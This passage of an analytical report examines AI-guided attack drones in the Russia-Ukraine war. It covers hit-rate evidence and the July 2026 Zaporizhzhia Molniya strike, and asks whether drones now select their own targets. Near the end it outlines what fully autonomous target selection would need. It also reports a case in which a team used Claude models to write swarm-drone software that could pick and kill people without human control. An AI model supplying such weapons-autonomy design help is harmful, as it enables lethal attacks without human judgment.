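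Most of the detail comes from Beskrestnov's posts and from Ukrainian intelligence, which publishes photographs and parts lists on the War&Sanctions portal. The parts lists are fairly trustworthy because manufacturers and outside experts can check the components they name. Descriptions of what the drone does on its own are less trustworthy. Ukraine wants tighter sanctions and more air-defence missiles, and alarming descriptions of Russian drones help it argue for both.

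Wrecks are also an uneven sample of the drones Russia flies. A drone that explodes on its target leaves less to examine than one that falls in a field. Jamming brings down many drones that depend on radio or satellites but not those that guide themselves, so self-guided drones may make up a larger share of the drones flown than of the wrecks examined.

Molfar traced Russian development through patents and correspondence. In 2022 Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, discussed drone cameras and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for recognizing military equipment automatically, searching for objects by image, and guiding aircraft. In 2023 Alexei Florov, a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros, told the defence ministry about talks with Stanislav Ashmanov's team on a guidance system for FPV drones.

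Hackers took more than 100 gigabytes of files from Albatros. Defence Blog's *Kaspersky Lab helps develop new spy drones for Russian army* reports that InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group, says the files show the company working with the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky Lab on onboard AI for drones. Letters and patents like these are useful because Russians wrote them for other Russians or for a patent office, not to impress Ukraine's allies. They show that developers wanted automatic guidance early in the war, but not that a particular patent was used in a particular drone.

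### Two Russian reports on the Bumblebee

Russian analysts have examined Ukraine's drones in the same way, and their mistakes show how this kind of analysis can go wrong. In April 2025 the Center for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a drone manufacturer near Moscow, published a study of a damaged Bumblebee. The company praised the electronics and said the drone could fly complex routes in total radio silence, without navigation systems or even a pilot. It also assumed the design descended from the small helicopter NASA flew on Mars, and nicknamed the drone Marsianin, "the Martian".

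In May, the Novorossiya Assistance Coordination Center, an ultranationalist group that equips Russian soldiers, followed with a 49-page report by Aleksandr Lyubimov. He found a photograph of a Bumblebee on Reddit. The user who posted it had got a broken one from the rubbish at a National Guard facility in Michigan. Lyubimov was right to suspect an American connection and to judge that the drone was still in combat trials. He wrote that there were "no effective countermeasures against it".

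These reports support what Ukrainian crews say about jamming, since Russian soldiers near Kupiansk and Kharkiv had also seen Bumblebees fly through it. But a reader of only the first report might think the Bumblebee needed no person, when its crews had to mark every target. A Ukrainian description of the V2U could overstate its autonomy in the same way, even if the list of components is correct. Russian analysts also have their own reasons to raise the alarm. One report came from a drone manufacturer, and Lyubimov organizes combat-drone exhibitions.

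### How the two sides compare

Ukraine has probably fielded many more small drones with target lock than Russia. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, while the highest estimate for the Russian swarm drone, probably the V2U, was 50 a day in May 2025. Some of the apparent gap may be due to publicity, since Ukrainian companies advertise their sales and Russian ones mostly don't. But Russia's heavy use of fibre-optic drones at short range suggests that much of the gap is real. The Molniya may have narrowed it by mid-2026, though Beskrestnov says only "en masse" and gives no number.

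Russia's jet-powered long-range drones carried out 3,500 strikes in September 2026, according to Loh, or about 117 a day. That is close to the roughly 110 Hornets a day that Ukraine used over three months of the same year. Nobody has published how many of the Russian drones had Susanin.

Fixed-wing drones seem to suit this software better than quadcopters. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Ukrainian media in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones but only "mediocrely" on the small drones at the front, whose cameras couldn't recognize a target from 500 metres. The Lancet, V2U, Molniya and Geran all have fixed wings, as does Ukraine's Hornet.

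Ukraine has had better data for training the software. Its Delta system combines pictures from drones, satellites and ground cameras, and a linked program finds targets in the video. In mid-2025 Russia was still trying to build something similar, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and tighter state control threatened to slow the volunteer groups behind many of its drones. Ukraine was short of money, computing power and AI specialists.

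Both armies depend on foreign electronics. Most of the V2U's parts are Chinese, but it also has an American Nvidia computer and Wi-Fi adapter, a Japanese image sensor and an Irish relay. The Geran-5 contains chips from Texas Instruments and other American companies, along with German and Chinese parts, according to Militarnyi's *Study Finds Russian Geran-5 Drone Relies on American and German Components*. The Molniya models share largely standardized electronics, mostly from China.

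Sanctions have made these parts harder to buy but haven't stopped the trade. Russian companies have acquired more than $108 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion, according to an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, summarized in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Molniya Drone Family Expands*. That figure covers all Nvidia products, most of which may have nothing to do with drones. But if a drone computer costs about $500, a tenth of the money would buy more than 20,000.

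Simple guidance needs even less computing power. Chivers found that Ukrainian drones often run their software on Raspberry Pi computers, and Molfar says such a computer, or a Chinese equivalent, can keep a drone on a target an operator has chosen. Restricting advanced chips might therefore slow the spread of drones that recognize targets, but it would do little to slow the spread of those that only follow a marked object or match terrain.

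The two sides also use the technology against different targets, partly because their communications differ. Ukraine's best-known self-guided drones attack vehicles on supply roads, while Russia's terrain-matching Gerans attack fixed sites at known coordinates. Ukrainian crews can often watch a road through Starlink and mark a truck when they find one. Russia lost much of its access to Starlink in February 2026, and mesh networks need relays that Ukraine can jam or destroy.

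Molfar argues that this gives Russia a strong reason to build drones that need no operator, because only such drones can hunt moving targets far behind the front without a long-range link. Molfar also thinks they need not be very accurate, because Russia could make up for even a 25 percent error rate by launching more.

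## How much more often do self-guided drones hit?

Self-guided drones probably hit more often than ordinary ones where the enemy is jamming, but no published count shows by how much. The best-known figures, a rise in hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, come from interviews. The most detailed log of ordinary FPV sorties suggests that an experienced team could at most double its hit rate with self-guidance, although beginners may gain much more.

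### The claims and the evidence behind them

The earliest of the familiar figures come from Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence start-ups. He told Reuters in July 2024, in a report that Kyiv Post carried, that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. Jamming was lowering these rates. He expected drones operated by AI to hit about 80 percent of the time, but he made this forecast when few units had such drones.

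In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Bondar wrote that self-guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that a target which used to take eight or nine drones now often took one or two. The evidence was that several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed that the percentages were correct. Bondar gave no count of launches. Guided drones were also few at the time, and forces used them for selected missions.

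The CSIS figures are not quite consistent. Frontline operators said that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 percent. Eight months earlier, Makarchuk had given 30 to 50 percent as the range for most units. Jamming may have lowered ordinary units' success rates that much in the meantime, or the two sources may have defined success differently. The size of the improvement depends on the starting point, since 80 percent is eight times a beginner's 10 percent but only 1.6 times a skilled pilot's 50 percent.

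Manufacturers give similar numbers. The Bumblebee sales pamphlet that Chivers obtained advertised an "over 70-percent direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance". It is unclear what the 70 percent is a share of, but it can't be all Bumblebee flights, because crews also use the drone to carry radio relays and deliver blood to medics in bunkers.

The Fourth Law has given three different ranges for how much its TFL-1 module increases the effectiveness of FPV drones. Its founder, Azhnyuk, said in June 2025 that the module made them two to three times as effective, according to dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*. A month later, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) put the range at two to five times. In September, Azhnyuk told UNITED24 Media that it was two to four times, and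 DroneXL (2026) still quoted that range the following July, when pilots had been flying with the module for 16 months. None of these statements included the number of launches or the same crews' hit rate without the module.

A fourfold increase in hit rate is possible only for crews that start at 25 percent or below. A crew that already hits with 43 percent of its drones would have to reach 172 percent.

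Ukraine's Arms Monitor also reports a combat hit rate of around 80 percent for The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis-10, again without giving a count. The company also quotes about 80 percent for its anti-Shahed module, but that figure measures how accurately the software recognizes objects, not how often drones hit their targets.

Velhan relayed soldiers' counts from two small sets of TFL-1 launches. One unit scored ten hits out of ten in trials, and the Nemesis brigade scored roughly ten out of 20 in its first combat strikes. If the true hit rate were the same in both, results this far apart would occur only about 1 percent of the time, so the trials were probably easier than combat. Ten hits in 20 is consistent with a true rate between about 27 and 73 percent. That interval narrowly excludes the middle of CSIS's range and easily includes the rates that skilled crews get without guidance.

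NORDA Dynamics has been more cautious about its own product. Vovchuk told Reuters in 2024 that the company couldn't always confirm strikes visually because its drones attack targets surrounded by jammers. By then it had delivered over 10,000 copies of its software and was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets. We can infer almost nothing about the hit rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the 10,000 copies had been flown, or against what targets.

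### How many drones one target takes

If each drone has the same chance p of hitting, a hit takes 1/p drones on average. A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit needs more. The chance that n drones all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, n must be large enough to bring the chance of all missing down to 10 percent or less.

| Hit rate | Where the rate comes from | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
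|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | New pilots, according to Makarchuk | 10 | 22 |
| 15% | Middle of CSIS's range without guidance | 6.7 | 15 |
| 43% | Jajcay's team, without guidance | 2.3 | 5 |
| 50% | Nemesis brigade's first 20 strikes with TFL-1 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | Middle of CSIS's range with guidance | 1.3 | 2 |

CSIS's "eight or nine" drones correspond to a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent, and its "one or two" to 50 percent or more. Both rates are consistent with the percentages in the same report, but this is weak support because the interviewees could have calculated one set of numbers from the other.

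The last column assumes that each try is independent, which is often false. Suppose half of all targets have a jammer that stops every radio-controlled drone, and the other half have no jammer and are hit by 30 percent of the drones sent at them. The average hit rate is still 15 percent, but 15 drones sent at a jammed target will all fail, and no number of drones will raise the overall chance of a hit above 50 percent. At Borysivka, Russian jammers stopped both of the ordinary quadcopters and would probably have stopped a third. Guidance may therefore help more against a jammed target than the averages suggest. Guided drones can also fail together, for instance when every pilot in turn marks the same decoy.

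When only some drones hit more often, the fleet's total hits rise by a smaller factor. If half of Ukraine's drones became four times as likely to hit and the rest were unchanged, total hits would rise to 2.5 times their previous number. Breaking Defense reckoned that giving half the drones AI guidance, with each of those three or four times as likely to hit, would produce "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

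### What happened to Jajcay's drones

Jajcay kept and published statistics on his own team's sorties, including the failures, which makes them more useful than any of the figures above. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded. In about 10 percent, it hit the target but the charge didn't go off. Radio trouble of every kind ended about 37 percent. The remaining sorties, roughly 10 percent, failed for other reasons, such as flat batteries, trees, power lines and plain misses.

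Of every 100 sorties the team flew, 37 ended in radio trouble. Of the other 63, 43 succeeded, or 68 percent. If terminal guidance had rescued all 37 and they had succeeded at the same rate, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to 68 percent, making it 1.6 times as high.

If the guidance had also prevented every crash and miss, the rate would have reached only about 81 percent, or 1.9 times the original, because nearly a fifth of the drones that hit the target still wouldn't have exploded (10 out of 53). Better fuses could raise it further, but that would be separate from any improvement in guidance.

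Even 68 percent is probably too high, because a drone that loses its link several kilometres out has nothing to lock on to. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object. A module that locks on from 500 metres away can overcome these, but Russia also has large jammers that cover much wider areas. Jajcay doesn't say how far from the target his team's drones were when they lost contact.

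Fibre-optic drones provide a rough check because their link cannot be jammed. Yas estimates that they hit 50 percent of the time, which suggests that drones often miss even without jamming, though snagged cables may explain some of the misses.

Counting duds as hits, Jajcay's team hit the target with 53 of the 63 drones whose radio kept working, or 84 percent. That is higher than 75 percent, the middle of CSIS's range for self-guided drones, and fits the Khartia technicians' view that skilled pilots are more accurate.

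A hit didn't always add much, though, because most of the team's targets had already been struck by a mortar or by a bomb from a reusable drone. Less than 10 percent of sorties did something only an FPV drone could do, such as precisely hitting a target no other weapon could reach. These sorties tend to involve small targets such as doorways and cellar entrances, where terminal guidance is least precise. ZIR's maker told CSIS that its kit is accurate to roughly 90 centimetres, which is good enough for a truck but is about the full width of a door.

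### Could guidance cure 71 percent of misses?

To raise the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, guidance would have to turn 60 of every 85 failed sorties into hits, or about 71 percent. In Jajcay's team, preventing every loss to radio trouble would have eliminated only 44 percent of the failures. Perfect guidance that also prevented every crash and miss would have eliminated 67 percent.

A less experienced team has more to gain from self-guidance. The operators CSIS cites put the success rate of typical FPV missions at 10 to 15 percent and that of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent, so a lack of skill seems to account for 15 to 40 failed sorties in every 100. Adding the 37 that Jajcay's team lost to radio trouble gives 52 to 77. The required 60 falls within that range, so link loss and pilot error together could account for enough of the misses in a badly jammed sector with inexperienced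 pilots.

The software seems to help with pilot error. Mex, the pilot who hit what looked like a tank, told Hunder that it has been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that if a pilot marks a car imprecisely, it will shift the mark onto the car. An instructor told CSIS that soldiers can learn to use the guidance in hours or even minutes, although they still have to fly the drone to the target area.

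But the software would have to prevent nearly all of these failures to reach 75 percent. If a fifth of charges failed to explode, as in Jajcay's team, 92 percent of drones would have to reach the target for 75 percent to succeed. Only 8 in every 100 could then be lost to flat batteries, nets, trees, bad weather, early link loss and software errors. It seems more likely that CSIS's interviewees counted duds as hits, or left out the drones that never got close enough to lock on. CSIS blames the low success rate of ordinary drones on pilot error, jamming, the radio horizon and moving targets. Terminal guidance can help with all four, but CSIS doesn't mention faulty equipment.

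### One log, many hit rates

Much of the difference between the published figures could come from what people count. Jajcay's log alone gives a wide range of hit rates:

| What counts as a try | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every mission that command requested | Explosion on the target | 20–30% |
| Every drone the team prepared | Explosion on the target | About a third |
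| Every sortie flown | Explosion on the target | 43% |
| Every sortie flown | Contact with the target, even by a dud | 53% |
| Sorties without radio trouble | Contact with the target, even by a dud | 84% |

The first row includes the missions that the team turned down because of weather, technical problems or jamming. Including them lowers the figure from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent, so the team must have declined between 30 and 53 percent of requests. The second row accounts for the quarter of drones that faults kept on the ground.

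A comparison that took the first row for ordinary drones and the last for guided ones would show a gain of about three to four times, even if the drones were identical. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a soldier complaining about ordinary drones naturally thinks of all the ones that never reached a target, while an engineer reporting on a target lock naturally starts counting when the pilot switches it on. If 30 of every 100 guided drones are lost on the way and 75 percent of the rest hit, the engineer can correctly report a hit rate of 75 percent and the unit's commander 53 percent.

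A drone can also hit its target without disabling it. In April 2025, it took hits from two Bumblebees to stop an armoured vehicle. Self-guided drones may need more hits per kill than drones flown by a skilled pilot, because they often miss a tank's weak point.

### Who gets the guided drones

Comparing the hit rates of guided and ordinary drones can exaggerate the benefit of guidance, because better crews tend to get better drones. Chivers found that the units working with Schmidt's company were among the best managed in Ukraine, and Khartia assigned its Bumblebees only to important missions. Suppose experienced crews hit 50 percent of the time with ordinary drones and beginners hit 10 percent. If only the experienced crews receive guided drones, and their hit rate rises to 75 percent, guided drones will appear to hit 7.5 times as often as ordinary ones, even though guidance raised the experienced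 crews' hit rate by a factor of only 1.5.

The choice of targets can exaggerate the benefit too. A pilot can only lock on to something the camera shows clearly, so a count of locked targets leaves out those hidden by trees or fog.

But the choice of targets can also hide the benefit of self-guidance. If crews save their guided drones for targets protected by jammers, as NORDA's customers seem to have done, those drones may hit no more often than ordinary drones sent at easy targets. The Nemesis brigade's ten hits in 20 would be a mediocre result in an open field but an excellent one against targets that no ordinary drone could reach.

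Ukraine's reward system gives units another reason to favour guided drones in their reports. Units earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment. A kill with a guided drone earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. Vyriy's drone with a TFL-1 module cost 18,500 hryvnias in September 2025, so the extra point is worth more than half its price. Inventing a hit is hard because kills must be confirmed, but a unit could still report a kill as guided when the pilot flew the drone all the way to the target. It might also use its guided drones on easy targets to collect the extra points.

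The hardest problem is that pilots lose the drone's video when the link drops. They often can't see whether the attacks that depend on guidance hit, unless another drone is watching, as one was at Borysivka. Counting all unseen attacks as misses understates the hit rate, but leaving them out makes the rate depend on which attacks happened to be clearly visible.

### National totals and long-range drones

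Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone strikes on video in 2025, nearly a third of them against soldiers, according to DroneXL (2026). The defence ministry announced the total at an awards event for drone units in January 2026 (Army Technology, 2026). The total includes only successful strikes, but two other figures give a rough idea of the number of attempts.

Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, or at least 2.4 million over the year. That would make the success rate 34 percent at most. The Institute for the Study of War says Ukraine made close to 3 million FPV drones that year, which would make the rate about 27 percent.

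Both estimates are very rough. A reusable bomber drone can make many strikes, some of the drones made in 2025 were probably still in storage at the end of the year, and many hits are never filmed. If reusable bombers made half of the recorded strikes, the rate for one-way drones would drop to about 14 to 17 percent. So the totals can't show whether CSIS's starting figure or Makarchuk's is more accurate.

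National hit totals also don't show the effect of self-guidance. If 5 percent of drones were self-guided and hit five times as often as the others, the national total would be only 20 percent higher than if none were self-guided. Changes in weather, Russian tactics or drone supply could easily hide a difference of that size.

Some of the lowest success rates reflect failures unrelated to terminal guidance. In attacks on well-defended sites in Russia, about 10 out of 100 to 150 long-range drones typically get through, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. In Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia's billion-dollar air defenses*, a Ukrainian officer gave a higher rate of 20 to 30 percent for long-range drones in 2026. Both figures count drones that get past the defences, most of which shoot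 at them. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that has been shot down, so these figures aren't evidence against it.

The Russian unit's figure of 90 percent failures around Bakhmut, relayed by EurAsian Times, is at least about FPV drones, and it matches the bottom of CSIS's range for ordinary ones. But that unit and Ukrainian guidance companies both benefit from making ordinary drones look bad, so the match is weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

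### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would have the same crews fly the same model of drone, with the guidance switched on or off at random. The random assignment should happen after command has chosen the target and before the drone takes off, so that nobody can keep the guided drones for easy attacks. The results should include every drone assigned, even those that never take off. A second drone should film each attack from outside the jammed area, and someone who doesn't know whether the guidance was on should judge the result. Recording how far each drone was from its target when it lost its link would also help show how many losses a lock on the target could have prevented.

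The trial needn't be large. If guidance really raised the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, about ten drones with it and ten without would usually be enough to show a difference. Detecting a rise from 43 to 68 percent would take about 60 of each, or 120 in total. Ukraine used up that many drones in less than half an hour on average in 2025. While modules are scarce, some drones have to fly without them anyway, so choosing which ones at random would burden the crews very little.

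Ukrainian units may already have much of the data. Khartia's commander, Colonel Daniel Kitone, told Chivers that the brigade collects "a lot of statistics and data" and uses them to plan operations. Ukraine has a good reason to keep hit rates by target and type of jammer secret, because Russia would learn from them which of its jammers still work.

An army doesn't need to know the exact gain to decide whether to buy the modules. A module that adds 20 percent to the cost of a drone pays for itself once it raises the number of hits by a fifth, from 43 to 52 percent for a team like Jajcay's or from 15 to 18 percent for a weak one. Jajcay's team lost 37 of every 100 sorties to radio trouble and would have needed to rescue only about 13 of them to reach 52 percent. Guidance that works even moderately well against small jammers could probably do that. The present figures are good enough to justify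 buying the modules, but not to support plans that assume one or two drones per target.

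## Have drones begun to choose their own targets?

Some probably have, but in the best-documented case the choice was narrow. In July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, carrying software that Ukrainian investigators say could look for propane tanks when it arrived. Two Ukrainians have described Ukrainian drones that chose their own targets, one in a trial against soldiers and one in strikes in Crimea, but nobody has published evidence for either account.

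### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Kramer (2026) reported the case for The New York Times that August in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. On 6 July a Molniya approached the city in a group of about six. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

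Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that people had chosen the station and left the software to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

Local air-defence officials say Russia has tested its autonomous drones on pumps and tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres. The reason is unclear, but possibly it is that a propane tank makes an easy test target. It doesn't move, and it looks much the same everywhere. If it burns, people will post pictures of the fire, so the developers can learn the result even if the drone sends nothing back.

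Kramer describes the system as experimental, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Russia had been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May. But three days before the strike, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov wrote that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas there in large numbers. Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) adds that he had earlier expected the drone's navigation, target acquisition and attack to become fully autonomous "in the near future". Russia may therefore have been using the airframe in large numbers while still testing the software that picks targets.

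### What investigators found and what they inferred

The claims about this drone come from several places, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| About six drones flew together without sending radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials |
| The drones had cameras but no antennas | Ukrainian investigators' examination of wreckage from this attack and others |
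| The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | The same examination; Nvidia confirmed it from photographs of two other drones |
| The software could recognize propane tanks | Ukrainian officials, who say they read the unencrypted code |
| This drone was heading for a propane tank | Inference from the code and the route |

Nvidia identified the computer only from photographs and didn't examine the software. Times reporters took the photographs after Ukrainian officials showed them two Russian drones that had failed to explode. Meduza points out that the wreck of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the Times article.

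Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that she regarded the Nvidia computer as the strongest evidence of Russian trials of autonomous AI. But a drone could use the same module just to navigate by matching terrain images. Ukrainian intelligence also found the module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider. The radio silence suggests that no pilot was watching live video, but a drone navigating to preset coordinates by terrain images would also be silent.

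The case for machine selection therefore depends on the code, which only the Ukrainian side seems to have read. They could plausibly have done so, because the code would be easy to copy from the computer of an unexploded drone. If Ukraine released it, outside experts could settle much of the question by running it on pictures of the petrol station.

Even the code can't show whether the software had picked out a tank before the drone hit the wall. A flight log might, but Meduza's point-by-point summary of the evidence doesn't include one. People died because the drone failed to fly over a building, which could equally have happened with a drone sent to fixed coordinates. The crash shows that Russia was flying these drones over a city, but it reveals little about how well the software chooses targets.

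Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a Russian reply. In October 2026, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua was still reporting that analysis of the wreckage had shown that the drone chose its own target.

### Did people or software choose the target?

Outlets that summarized Kramer's report disagreed about what it showed. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described what experts believed were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kruta, in *Drone Guided Fully By AI Kills Three Civilians*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, wrote that people key in a general target and the AI is supposed to "fine-tune" it. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, made the strongest claim, that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In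 fact, people selected the station, and the drone never reached it.

Semafor and Kruta mostly disagree about what counts as the target. People chose the station, and the software was going to choose a tank. If the station was the target, the software only refined the aim. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't settle the disagreement, because it depends on whether an operator selects the target but sets no standard for how specific a target has to be.

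In the strict sense, machine selection means that software picks the particular object to strike. The Molniya does this if the investigators read its code correctly. X-Drone's software does too, and Ukrainian units were using it by 2025 to find fuel tanks and ships at places people had chosen. The Zaporizhzhia case was therefore probably not the first use of the technique. Bondar claimed only that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

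But the strict definition groups very different choices together. A more useful test is whether the people who launched the drone could have marked the object in a picture before take-off. At a petrol station they could have, because the fuel tanks don't move and a recent aerial photograph would show each one. The software still selects a target in flight, but this is close to finer aiming, because a person could have made the same choice beforehand and every object the software might choose lies within a few dozen metres.

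Suppose the same crew sends a drone to search 20 kilometres of road for any truck. The crew cannot mark a particular truck in advance, because it may not be on the road yet. They know what kind of object the drone will attack and roughly where, but not which truck, when, what it is carrying or who will be near it. The software might find an army fuel tanker or a bakery's delivery truck. This is machine selection in the full sense, even though people chose the road and the type of target.

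Some cases fall in between. A crew could mark a parked aircraft in that morning's satellite picture, but the aircraft may have left by the time the drone arrives. If the software then picks another from the same row, the choice is wider than at the petrol station and much narrower than on the road.

### A trial against soldiers

The widest choice of targets reported for a drone comes from a trial in Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone company Aero Center, disclosed the trial two years later in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

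Crews launched the drones towards the front, then switched them into "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched a defined area and attacked what it found. After that, the drones had no link to anyone and sent no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

If the account is accurate, this was clearly machine selection, because the software chose whom to kill within an area that people had chosen. The crew couldn't have marked the soldiers beforehand. Kokhanovskyy describes no attempt to distinguish between kinds of target, and the only limit he mentions is the boundary of the area.

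Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten quadcopters hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. If each target took one drone, about three in ten drones hit something, which is no better than an ordinary crew with a pilot. The area may have held few targets, but the figure doesn't fit the claim that everything there would be dead.

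The evidence for the trial is thin. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, and he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal treats the trial as unconfirmed. The drones sent nothing back, so somebody must have learned the result another way, perhaps from a reconnaissance drone overhead. Its footage would be the simplest confirmation. Kokhanovskyy also said that his company had not repeated the trial, so even if it happened as described, it shows what was possible in 2024 but isn't evidence of normal Ukrainian practice.

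### Strikes in Crimea

The other Ukrainian account comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister for six months until President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. He told The New York Times about a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes in occupied Crimea but was not mass-producing it, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026).

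Fedorov would have known about such a programme, and the modest claim that it was still being tested makes the account more believable. But he has long promoted robotic warfare, and he listed this drone among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector. The report doesn't name the maker or say when the tests took place, how many drones flew or what they attacked. The tests were like the Zaporizhzhia case if the drones went to an airfield or fuel depot to find one type of object, but went much further if the drones patrolled roads for vehicles. Meduza notes that no deaths from the tests have been reported.

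These disclosures seem to conflict with what outsiders had found. Chivers concluded that no drone publicly known by the end of 2025 automated every step of an attack. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, describes drones on both sides that could increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control, and sometimes completed the final seconds alone. But Chivers's conclusion didn't cover drones that were still secret at the end of 2025. Kokhanovskyy's trial became public only in June 2026, and Fedorov spoke at the end of that July.

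Bondar's 2025 report for CSIS is harder to reconcile with the trial, because it said that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". But it counted a system as autonomous only if it could achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A quadcopter that attacks anything it sees inside a boundary selects its own targets but arguably doesn't meet that standard. This kind of selection is the most dangerous, yet it may need the least capable software because the drone doesn't have to tell a truck from a tractor.

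In late 2025, Ukrainian officials were also cautious in public. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said that a fully computer-guided system didn't exist yet, although Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices", according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* judged that full autonomy was far from achievable and likely to remain so, partly because of hardware limits. That forecast now seems overstated, at least for fixed objects, because the computer in the Molniya costs only a few hundred dollars.

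### From a marked target to an unmarked one

In an ordinary self-guided attack, the person's part ends once the target is marked, as a simulation by the American AI company Anthropic shows. For *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers had AI models write guidance code for a simulated quadcopter. Each launch began 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle, which was marked with a box in the first camera frame. The code then had to follow the vehicle, estimate where it was going and steer the drone into it without further help.

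The box serves the same purpose as a pilot's mark. If recognition software drew the box instead, the drone would select its target as well as complete the attack. Only that input would have to change, and the code that follows the vehicle and steers the drone could stay the same.

A useful drone of this kind needs more than that, however:

- It has to reach the right area without a pilot and, in much of Ukraine, without satellite navigation. Terrain matching can do this.
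- It has to find possible targets. The Bumblebee's software already draws squares around soldiers and vehicles for its pilot.
- It needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the one with the highest confidence score, or attacking a fuel tanker before a truck. The makers of the ZIR module say it can already decide which of several targets to attack first.
- It needs rules for when not to attack, and for what to do if the battery is nearly flat and it has found nothing.

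The last is probably the hardest, because developers have to foresee when the drone should hold back. A pilot who sees something odd can hesitate, circle or give up without anyone having planned for it.

Searching also creates far more chances for error than following a marked object. Suppose the recognition software mistakes one in every 100 other objects for a truck, and the drone passes 200 cars, sheds and bushes along a road before it reaches a real truck. The chance that it attacks something else first is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With only 20 other objects in view, as there might be at a petrol station, the chance is about 18 percent. Lowering the risk on the road to 18 percent would require an error rate of one in 1,000. Real errors are less regular, but the difference helps explain why a developer might start with petrol stations.

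Following the target also remains difficult. In Anthropic's simulation, code written by the best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 percent of launches and one moving at road speed in 47 percent. The rate fell to 8 percent with a drab vehicle, and no model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. These results measure how well AI models write such code with 12 test launches, so fielded drones may do much better. But a drone that has to choose its target faces the same difficulties from further away, before anyone has confirmed that the vehicle is there.

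At least one group has tried to automate the whole attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a team, probably freelancers in Russia, that used the company's Claude models from mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. The team trained a classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly", and listed Russian equipment for the drones to spare. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. It could select targets, including people, and order the charge to detonate without human involvement.

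The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of its code on to real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that any drone flew with it. The company banned the accounts. It couldn't verify the team's claims of funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies, and judged that the team was not a state entity. The case is better evidence of how few people can attempt such a system than of what Russia has fielded. Telling friend from enemy by equipment type would also be unreliable in this war, because both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

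### Why the next step is small for a drone built to ignore jamming

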